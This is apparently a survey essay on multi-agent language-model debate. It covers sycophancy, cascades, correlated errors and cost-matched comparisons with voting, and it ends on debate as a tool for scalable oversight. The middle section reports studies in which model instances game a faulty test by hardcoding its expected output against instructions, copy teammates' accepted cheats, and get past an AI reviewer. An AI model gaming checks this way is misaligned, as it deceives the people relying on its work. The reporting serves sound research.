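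Models can also give way to bad arguments. Qian cites earlier work in which models abandoned correct answers after a debate partner objected with invalid reasoning, and changed what they said about facts they knew after repeated persuasion. Researchers often call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever view someone expresses. According to *The Cost of Consensus*, sycophancy is one reason that debates between copies of the same model amplified errors and often left the copies less accurate on hard benchmarks than one copy working alone.

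One instance giving way doesn't necessarily ruin a discussion. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that a cascade requires feedback, in which each choice becomes part of what the others see. Whether the group then recovers from a mistake depends on the strength of social influence relative to each model's independent judgment. A harness can limit the feedback by collecting every model's first answer before any model sees the others' answers, as Du and colleagues' method does.

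### Losing the task

A long discussion can also drift away from what the user asked. Suppose the question is 40 words and five instances write 300 words each. In the second round, every instance reads 1,500 words of answers, and the question makes up less than 3% of the text. If the user asked for a one-sentence answer or excluded a certain method, a few messages that don't comply can make the requirement look optional.

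*AgentCollabBench*, a test presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, separately measures whether a constraint survives pressure from peers and whether a false claim spreads through a group. None of the four models tested did best on everything. Qwen3.5 35B was best at keeping to instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini was best at resisting false beliefs. Who could read whose messages explained 7 to 40% of the variation in results. Earlier studies of debate found that this had little effect on accuracy, but they measured final answers, which can hide a lost constraint or a false claim that happened not to matter.

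### Bad examples spread even after rejection

An instance can also learn from a peer how to get a bad answer past a check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave models programming problems in which one test was faulty. A correct program would fail that test, and the only way to pass was to write code that produced the test's expected output, which the instructions forbade. An honest instance could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

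GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put instances in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's latest code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the instances that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The instances that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat wrote their own code instead of copying their teammate's word for word.

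Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may work as permission and that the teammate's code also shows how to pass. There is evidence for both explanations. With no example in view, 30 of 68 instances cheated when one sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for an instance working alone.

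The result matters for critique-and-revise loops because a reviewer did not solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected" in the record, but 59 of the 172 model instances that saw one still cheated afterward. Some loops, including *Self-Refine*, leave earlier drafts in the answerer's context. If a draft contains a tempting shortcut, it may be safer to remove the draft and pass on only the objection.

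Warnings worked better than rejections, especially when they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 instances cheated. After one message that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second message, two did. But when the record already labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after a warning, compared with 20% who cheated after the same warning without the label.

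Vaid also built networks of 256 instances in which each saw the code of six neighbors. One planted instance cheated in every round, and no code was labeled "accepted". The share of instances that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 instances followed the rule. In a separate experiment, instances that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem if the same conversation continued. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh instance took over with written notes.

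The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems that models could pass only by cheating. A wrong answer to an ordinary question doesn't help a model pass a test, so it may spread less easily.

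### Shared errors

Discussion works best when the instances make different mistakes, because one can then notice what another missed. Copies of a model share their training, so many developers use several different models instead, though this helps less than might be expected from the number of models.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a team of the best available models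 may be less varied than it seems.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that much of this correlation reflects the difficulty of the questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 5% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones wrong, with otherwise independent errors. They fail together on about 21% of all questions, compared with 12% if difficulty played no part. On 27,842 questions, the median measure of agreement between models was 0.498, but adjusting for difficulty left a correlation of −0.018. A newer test of ten models still found a small positive correlation between model families. The adjustment probably does little to show whether models choose the same wrong answer, which is what makes a false majority convincing.

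For a panel that averages its scores, a standard formula shows how much correlation costs. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 3.3.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of such a panel, compared reviews by up to eight models from different families with the original human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, and their combined reviews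 missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

The models then went through the later stages of conference review, in which reviewers read a defense of the paper, discuss it, and pass their views to a senior reviewer who decides. Their scores moved together, but the shared errors remained. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) also reports that reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together, but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including more varied models, lists of missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform, but none both restored the independence of the models' judgments and improved the panel's scores.

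The study measures agreement with people, who are not always right, and its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models found. One comparison also favors the human reviews, because the conference based its decisions on them. According to Newsroom America, all nine models acting as the senior reviewer disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones.

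Another recent study is much more favorable to AI reviewers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both studies can be right, because one AI review may be better than one human review, while a second and third AI review add less than a second and third human review would.

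Discussion itself can make errors more alike. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model instances that pay attention to only part of what they read. If attention is narrow, the group herds, and its effective number of independent opinions stays limited however many instances join. Broad attention lets a larger group pool more knowledge, but in their model only if communication runs in both directions and every instance has the same number of contacts. Shehata and Li (2026) report that, in 36 experiments on research, conversation and software tasks, adding instances to teams of mostly related models made wrong lines of reasoning more stable without making right answers more likely.

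### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Mixing models can make errors less alike, but it usually means adding weaker models. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 74% of the time, so the strong model would do better alone. If all three are instead right 70% of the time, the vote is right 78% of the time, so mixing helps.

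The original Mixture-of-Agents method combined outputs from different models. Self-MoA, from 2025, instead combines repeated outputs from one strong model, which Qian notes can outperform the mixture. These outputs still vary, and they give the model that writes the synthesis better drafts to work with.

More variety doesn't guarantee a better group answer. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, errors became clearly less correlated, but accuracy under voting rose by only 0.3 percentage points. The mixture that worked best among the proof systems, with Gemini 3.7 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs, had two models of nearly equal ability and a rule for choosing between their proofs. Before building a mixed team, a developer can use questions with known answers to check whether the models score about the same and whether one is often right where the other is wrong.

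### When the instances know different things

If all the instances receive the same prompt, their messages can't add information about the answer beyond what the prompt and the models' training already contain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version of this. Discussion may still help, because a model doesn't infer everything that follows from a text, but then it is only one of several ways to use more computation. Instances with different documents or test results could in principle give one another new information.

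Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose among four candidates. Each copy received the same four facts favoring the wrong candidate, but only two of the six facts favoring the right one. Together, the copies had enough information to choose correctly, but only if they shared it.

Every model instance mentioned all the facts it had been given privately in only 6% of the debates. The debates ended with the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote without discussion and 25% for a random guess. A single call to the same model with all the facts in its context was right 92.5% of the time.

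Conformity made the problem worse. About 79% of the first answers named the wrong candidate. When an instance and its four peers all did so, the instance changed its answer only 4.4% of the time. When the harness replaced the peers' messages with messages about other questions, the instance changed its answer 63.0% of the time. The irrelevant messages led to a score of 24.8%, which is slightly higher than with the real messages but no better than guessing.

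Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and stronger ones may share information better. But reasoning ability alone may not be enough. In a smaller test with 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, was always right when it had all the facts and never right when the harness split them among instances. About 94% of its text was private thinking that the other instances couldn't read. A developer should put all the evidence in one context if it fits. Otherwise, the harness could have each instance list its facts in a separate message before any of them gives an opinion.

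## Comparison with single-model prompting at equal cost

Many papers on multi-agent debate compare it with one direct answer from the same model, which takes a single call. If K instances each write a message in each of T rounds, the debate makes about KT calls, so five instances debating for three rounds make 15. A model that answered the question 15 times independently and took a vote would usually beat its own single answer too. Beating a single answer is therefore weak evidence that the exchange between instances helps. A fair test gives the single model the same resources as the debate.

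### How many samples a debate costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out rules for such comparisons under the name PACE, short for "Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation". One rule converts a debate into the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens. Suppose the prompt has c tokens and an answer has ℓ, so one sample costs c + ℓ. Each of the debate's KT calls reads the prompt and writes an answer, for a total of KT(c + ℓ). From the second round on, each of the K instances also reads the K − 1 answers that the others have just written, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the sum by the cost of one sample gives

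n = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 400, r is 0.8. For three instances and three rounds,

n = 3 · 3 + 2 · 3 · 2 · 0.8 = 9 + 9.6 = 18.6

The debate makes nine calls, but by this measure the fair comparison is a vote over about 19 samples. If every instance rereads all the messages from every earlier round, that number rises to 30.6.

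Two methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ in price, because providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. Nearly all the extra tokens in a debate are ones that the instances read. If reading a token cost a fifth as much as writing one, the same debate would cost as much as 11.3 samples. Debate also takes longer, because each round has to wait for the previous one, while independent samples can run at the same time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to measure: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and the use of tools or outside checkers. Researchers should decide which of them to match before they look at the results.

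A debate and a vote rarely use exactly the same amount of a resource, but the mismatch undermines the result only if the winner used more. If the vote uses no more than the debate and does at least as well, the debate wasn't worth any extra it used. To show that debate is better, it has to beat a vote that used at least as much. For example, a loss to a vote over nine samples is evidence against a debate of three instances over three rounds, but a debate that beats nine samples might still lose to 19. One check that needs no further calls is a vote over the debate's own first-round answers.

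### Tests up to 2025

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, ran an early test of this kind with GPT-3.5. They tried debate, voting and several other methods on seven sets of questions, with many settings for each method. No method was best on all seven. On US medical exam questions, the best setting of Du and colleagues' debate scored 64% and the best vote 60%, but on the medical questions in MMLU the vote scored 78% and the debate 73%. Debate did no better on the sets that require several steps of reasoning, where one might expect it to help.

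The results depended heavily on the settings. In the debate with assigned sides, Smit and colleagues told the negative side to agree with its opponent a set percentage of the time. On a set of medical exam questions, a high percentage improved accuracy by about 15%, and 90% turned the worst method into the best. However, little debate remains when one side agrees 90% of the time, and the team had chosen the setting using some of the same questions they used for the comparison. On counterintuitive arithmetic questions, more disagreement helped. The best setting for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

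In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes. Each debate used about six model calls. None of the five methods significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When voting and debate used similar numbers of tokens, voting usually scored higher. The table gives some of the scores for GPT-4o mini.

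| Benchmark | Direct answer | One step-by-step answer | Vote | Debate between equals | Debate with assigned sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 51.9 |

The MMLU row shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Debate between equals beat the direct answer by more than 9 points, but a single call told to think step by step beat the debate by 6. Part of that gap arose because the debate's prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and adding that instruction improved the debate's score. On MATH, debate between equals did beat the vote, by 1.4 points.

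AgentVerse produced one of the clearest gains for a debate method, scoring about 86% on the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 78% for one step-by-step answer. But its harness also ran the programs and passed on the results, which a single model could have used too.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about mixed-model teams. They chose GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random to write each response. With this mix, debate between equals averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama did. Single step-by-step answers from the two models averaged 72.5%.

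That average is a weak baseline, because a developer with access to both models would use the better one. GPT-4o mini's single step-by-step answers averaged 77.0% across the individual benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate. The comparison also lacks a vote over independent samples from both models, so the gain could have come from the discussion or just from using two different models.

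In experiments by Choi and colleagues, who argue that debate alone does not change expected accuracy, five instances answered each question, and the program either took a vote at once or let them debate for a second round before voting. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, accuracy over 14 combinations of model and benchmark averaged 67.0% for a single answer, 74.7% for the immediate vote and 71.5% for the vote after debate. Voting on the initial answers therefore gained 7.7 points over a single answer, and discussion reduced that gain by about 3 points, to 4.5.

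### Debate against separate revision

A debate lets each instance reconsider its own answer and also read the answers of others. *The Cost of Consensus*, from May 2026, separates these effects. Teams of ten copies of a small model worked on hard math and exam questions for three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy received its own previous answer and those of its nine peers. In the second condition, each copy revised alone and received only its own previous answer. In the third, it received reasoning that its peers had written about unrelated problems. In all three conditions, a vote over the ten final answers decided the result.

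| Model and test | Debate | Separate revision | Unrelated messages | Tokens, debate | Tokens, separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
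| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than separate revision in all six comparisons, even though it used two to three times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. Almost all of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's output was about the same length in both conditions (2,428 tokens against 2,336), but its input was 15,812 tokens in the debate and 3,060 without it.

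In five of the six rows, messages about other problems were at least as useful as messages about the problem being solved. This is some evidence that the content of the peers' messages did not help. But the unrelated messages still contained sound reasoning, so they may have shown the model useful methods.

Two details of the setup may have hurt the debates. The harness cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which could remove the step that another instance needed to see. It also limited answers on GSM-Hard to 350 tokens. In a pilot on MMLU-Hard, the same limit had led Ministral to write many answers in the wrong format, and longer answers in the debates could have made this worse on GSM-Hard. The limit, more than debate itself, may therefore explain why Ministral's score on GSM-Hard collapsed to below its single-answer score of 24.7%.

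Huang and colleagues found that models usually make their answers worse when they revise without outside information, but they tested one answer at a time. Here, ten copies revised separately and then voted, so the other copies could outvote one that made a bad revision. This may explain why separate revision succeeded here.

### Debate against nine samples

*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, from September 2026, covers far more models. It tests 23 open ones from eleven companies and research groups, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng chose small models because the strongest ones already answer nearly every question in common benchmarks correctly, so a debate could improve little. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, and the results were compared with a vote over nine independent samples. The table shows averages over all 23 models, with 100 questions per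 task.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tasks. Debate and the vote differed significantly only on CommonSenseQA, where the vote did better. Debate and the vote each used nine calls and generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens when input is included and took 1.6 times as long.

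About 7.6% of the instances' answers changed from wrong to right during the debates, and 4.0% changed from right to wrong. Debate can therefore correct some mistakes, but a vote over more samples removed at least as many. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat through the fifth round. A developer who uses debate can probably stop after two rounds and make a third fewer calls.

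The same experiments also compared debate in mixed teams with voting by the same models, which Zhang and colleagues' test did not. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, and a vote over nine samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The difference was small but significant, and a rerun with different questions gave almost the same result. Teams of five instances drawn from four models did as well in a debate as in a vote over 15 samples.

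Mixing models still helped. In 19 cases, a debate among weak or middling models beat the team's best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 points from a vote among the same models without debate.

The study also found an error that can make debate look worse than it is. The transcript grows with each round, and models that think at length can fill the context window, leaving no room for an answer. With one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in teams of seven, 93 to 100% of the final answers on three tasks were empty, and the program counted them as wrong. In one comparison, debate at first trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after the researchers reran the affected debates with larger windows. Tests of debate with reasoning models should therefore include a count of empty answers.

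### An audit and a new experiment

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 multi-agent setups from nine studies and sorted them by the baseline they were compared with. Five studies reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline such as a vote, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of these pairs, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

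Across 474 comparisons with a sampled baseline or a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points below single-model prompting and did no better than it in 74% of cases. They also trailed on average in each of the eight studies that supplied these comparisons. The gap was only 1.2 points in the two studies that matched a resource such as thinking tokens or the number of iterations, so debate under a strict budget looks closer to a tie than to a clear loss.

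This partly repeats evidence described above, because the nine studies include those of Smit, Zhang and Choi and their colleagues. The nine are also not a random sample. Six are skeptical audits, and Zhang and colleagues supplied 180 of the 516 setups. Excluding those 180 lowers the average gap from 4.2 to 2.9 points. Not all of the positive results are reliable. One method beat the baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but was 2.4 points behind in a later audit. Multi-agent systems were 7.7 points ahead when chains of thought were limited to 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, but 1.2 to 3.5 points behind with 500 or more.

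Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. At equal token use, voting led by an estimated 1.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 in favor of debate. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for debate, at least for this model, but not a small one.

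A vote over the first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and scored only 0.8 points lower, well within the noise. Mixture-of-agents, which ends in a synthesis instead of a vote, scored clearly lower than voting, by 7.2 points.

### Where debate has come out ahead

In 2026, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They compared voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents across many settings on MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They looked for the Pareto-optimal settings, which no other setting matched or beat in accuracy with less computation.

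Theirs is the only study in the audit where multi-agent systems were ahead on average, by 2.0 points over two setups. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts it as undecided, because the comparison uses scores read off a plot at roughly similar amounts of computation and does not match the budget for each question. That reservation is fair, but there is a good reason to expect such a result at large budgets. As the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so it fails on questions where that answer is wrong. An instance that reads ten answers might still recognize that a minority answer is right. Debate and synthesis are therefore most likely to beat voting when more samples no longer improve the vote.

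Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, writing that their method settles whether debate is worthwhile. In their method, Grok 4.1 without reasoning, GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2 debate for three rounds. Before each model writes, a small neural network decides which of the previous round's answers, including the model's own, that model will read. The network learns from up to 150 problems with known answers. It gets a reward when a message turns a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty when a message does the reverse.

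The table compares this trained debate with a full debate, in which every model reads everything, and with a vote over samples from the same three models. The last column gives the vote's cost as a percentage of the full debate's cost. The trained debate cost 98 to 99% as much as the full debate.

| Test | Trained debate | Full debate | Vote | Cost of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard | 68.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 108% |
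| GPQA Diamond | 68.7 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 57% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.3 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 79% |

On MATH-Hard, the vote scored 4.2 points lower than the trained debate despite its larger budget, so this comparison meets the standard for a win. On GPQA, the vote in the table used little more than half the debate's budget, but a vote over samples from Grok alone reached only 63.3% with 91% of the budget, so the debate's lead there also looks real. On MMLU-Pro, the debate leads by 0.16 points with a larger budget, which is not evidence of an advantage. The votes with smaller budgets may be fairer comparisons than they seem, because the table appears to list the best score at any budget. Its entry for voting with Mistral alone on GPQA is identical to Mistral's single answer, and in that case further samples had not helped.

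Each test had only 100 questions, so a 4-point lead is four questions. When Grok 4.1 became unavailable and Ye and colleagues switched to Grok 4.3, the trained debate's lead on MATH-Hard fell to 2.7 points, and the full debate scored slightly below the vote. The trained debate also used problems with known answers, while the vote did not. Those problems could have been used to train a program to weight each model's vote. The result is good evidence that choosing which messages to pass on can improve a debate among different models, but it doesn't settle whether debate beats single-model prompting at equal cost.

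Systems may also be able to reserve debate for questions that need it, as in the tests that started a debate only when the first answers differed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that debating only uncertain questions is better than always debating or always voting. Under its assumptions, the method costs less than constant debate, and its gain in accuracy is at least proportional to the share of uncertain questions. However, the guaranteed gain is over the answers of one leading model, which are easier to beat than a vote at the same cost.

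### What a message can add

These experiments usually gave every instance the same question and nothing else. Information theory helps explain why the messages then add so little information about the answer. Let Y be the right answer, X the text that every instance receives, and X₁ to X_K any evidence that only one instance has. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much information Z adds about Y when X is already known. If no instance has useful private evidence, then I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X) = 0.

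Everything in the transcript H comes from X, the private evidence and the random numbers used in sampling, which have nothing to do with the right answer. Processing evidence can't increase the information it contains about something else, a result known as the data processing inequality, so

I(Y; H | X) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X) = 0

An ideal reader with both the prompt and the transcript would therefore be no more accurate than one with the prompt alone.

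The proof assumes an ideal reader who has already worked out everything that follows from the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the prime factors of a very large number. The number determines its factors, so a message stating them gives the ideal reader no new information. The message would still be extremely useful to a model that can't find the factors, since it can easily check them by multiplying. Real models have limited computation, so, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the proof does not show that voting beats debate at equal cost, which has to be tested by experiment. The proof also leaves out tools that bring in new evidence, such as a program that runs code. If one model learned a relevant fact in training and another did not, that fact arguably counts as private evidence too.

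Instances of a model may need to exchange messages when each has only part of the evidence. Suppose three instances each receive one random bit, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Even two of the bits give no information about the answer, so each instance can only guess, and a vote over a thousand guesses is no more accurate. If the instances share their bits, any of them can count the ones and answer correctly.

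Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B different subsets of the facts about four candidates, so it should therefore have suited debate well. It did in one respect, since debate was right 18.2% of the time, while a vote over 30 samples, which used almost the same number of tokens, was right only 1.0% of the time. Voting did worse with 30 samples than with five because each copy saw more evidence for the wrong candidate. Most samples therefore favored that candidate, and a larger vote picks the majority answer more reliably.

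The debate beat voting but did worse than random guessing and worse than a debate with irrelevant messages. Its lead over voting isn't evidence that the instances combined their facts, because anything that moved them away from the wrong majority answer would have raised the score. The single call with all the facts was far more accurate and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

An exploratory test on 80 programming problems is more encouraging. The instances again had different information, but the harness also checked their code. Real messages beat irrelevant ones by 8.7 points, although the 95% interval extended slightly below zero. Conversation seems most likely to bring a real benefit when the instances have separate evidence and an outside check, but researchers have hardly tested this combination.

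### Essays and other free-form answers

Almost all of these tests rely on answers that software can count, so they exclude essays. Generated programs are also hard to count, which is why Zhang and colleagues left voting out of their programming tests, but a test harness can run several programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

Even when there is no vote, as with essays, the single model should get as many calls as the debate rather than just one draft. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the debate with a simpler procedure that uses as many tokens, in which the model writes several independent drafts and then, in one further call, reads them all and either picks the best or combines them. This is a minimal form of conversation, because the final call reads other instances' work. If a longer conversation does no better, its additional rounds are not worthwhile.

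The token formula can be adapted to this case. With k drafts, the procedure makes k + 1 calls, and the last call also reads the k drafts, so it costs as much as

k + 1 + kr

single drafts. If r is 0.8, nine drafts and a synthesis cost 17.2, slightly less than the 18.6 for three instances debating over three rounds. The debate would also need a final call to turn its three last versions into one essay, which allows the simpler procedure another draft or two.

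A program could also choose the draft that is most similar to the others on average, without another call to a language model. Like a vote, this works because facts that appear in most drafts are more likely to be right, but it would be a poor way to find an unusually good essay. For that, best-of-n selection with a separate scorer is a better comparison, as long as the debate can use the same scorer.

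Direct evidence on free-form answers is limited. Du and colleagues found that debate made biographies of computer scientists more accurate, but they compared it only with a single draft and a self-check. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* repeated the task with nine independent biographies as the baseline. Three judge models used a reference article to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Of the claims they could verify, 54.6% were correct in single biographies, 55.6% after a debate, and 64.6% in the nine independent biographies. But the last figure pools the claims from all nine texts, which no model had to merge into one readable biography. Pooling may explain part of the 9-point lead over debate, and merging the texts could reduce that lead by dropping correct claims or keeping false ones.

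## Debate as a way to supervise AI

Even when a debate doesn't improve the models' own answers, it can help someone else judge them. Irving and colleagues proposed using debate for this kind of oversight in 2018. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers. If the raters can't distinguish a sound answer from one that only looks sound, the model learns to write answers that look sound. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't check unaided.

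### Why a weak judge might be enough

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner and might be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

In the vacation example, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind.

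The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments and replies, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. If both debaters choose their strongest move at every step, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go and learn which of two experts probably plays better, without understanding their moves.

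The paper also has a mathematical version, in which the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of a practical computation. With one system proposing a solution x to a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) is true,

which make up the class NP. If a second system can reply with an objection y, the form becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true,

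and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,600 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to a half that she got wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a part she has miscounted. After about 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

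The proof assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their test with handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate needs some evidence of this kind that nobody can fake.

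The table compares this proposal with debate for better answers.

| | Debate for better answers | Debate for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A more accurate answer from the group | A more accurate verdict from a judge who is weaker than the debaters |
| Who decides | A vote, a consensus or a synthesis, or sometimes a judge | A judge, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one |
| What the debaters are rewarded for | Usually nothing, because there is no training, but their prompts ask for a correct answer | Winning over the judge |
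| What is kept | The final answer | The verdict, as a training signal, and eventually the trained model |
| What counts as success | Higher accuracy than one model at the same cost | A judge who is right more often than without the debate, even when a debater defends a wrong answer |

Debates meant to supervise AI and debates meant to improve answers can both have opposing sides and a judge. Liang and colleagues, for example, assigned sides and used a judge, but their goal was to get a better answer.

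### Consultancy and the hidden text

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, introduced this comparison. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate training in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

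Michael described these experiments in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Human debaters, including half of New York University's debate team, argued over questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. They could show the judge verified quotations. Judges were right significantly more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

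Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then ran similar tests with language models as debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate again beat consultancy, including with human judges. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, as the 2018 proposal requires. In consultancy, a more persuasive AI made the judge less accurate. However, Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

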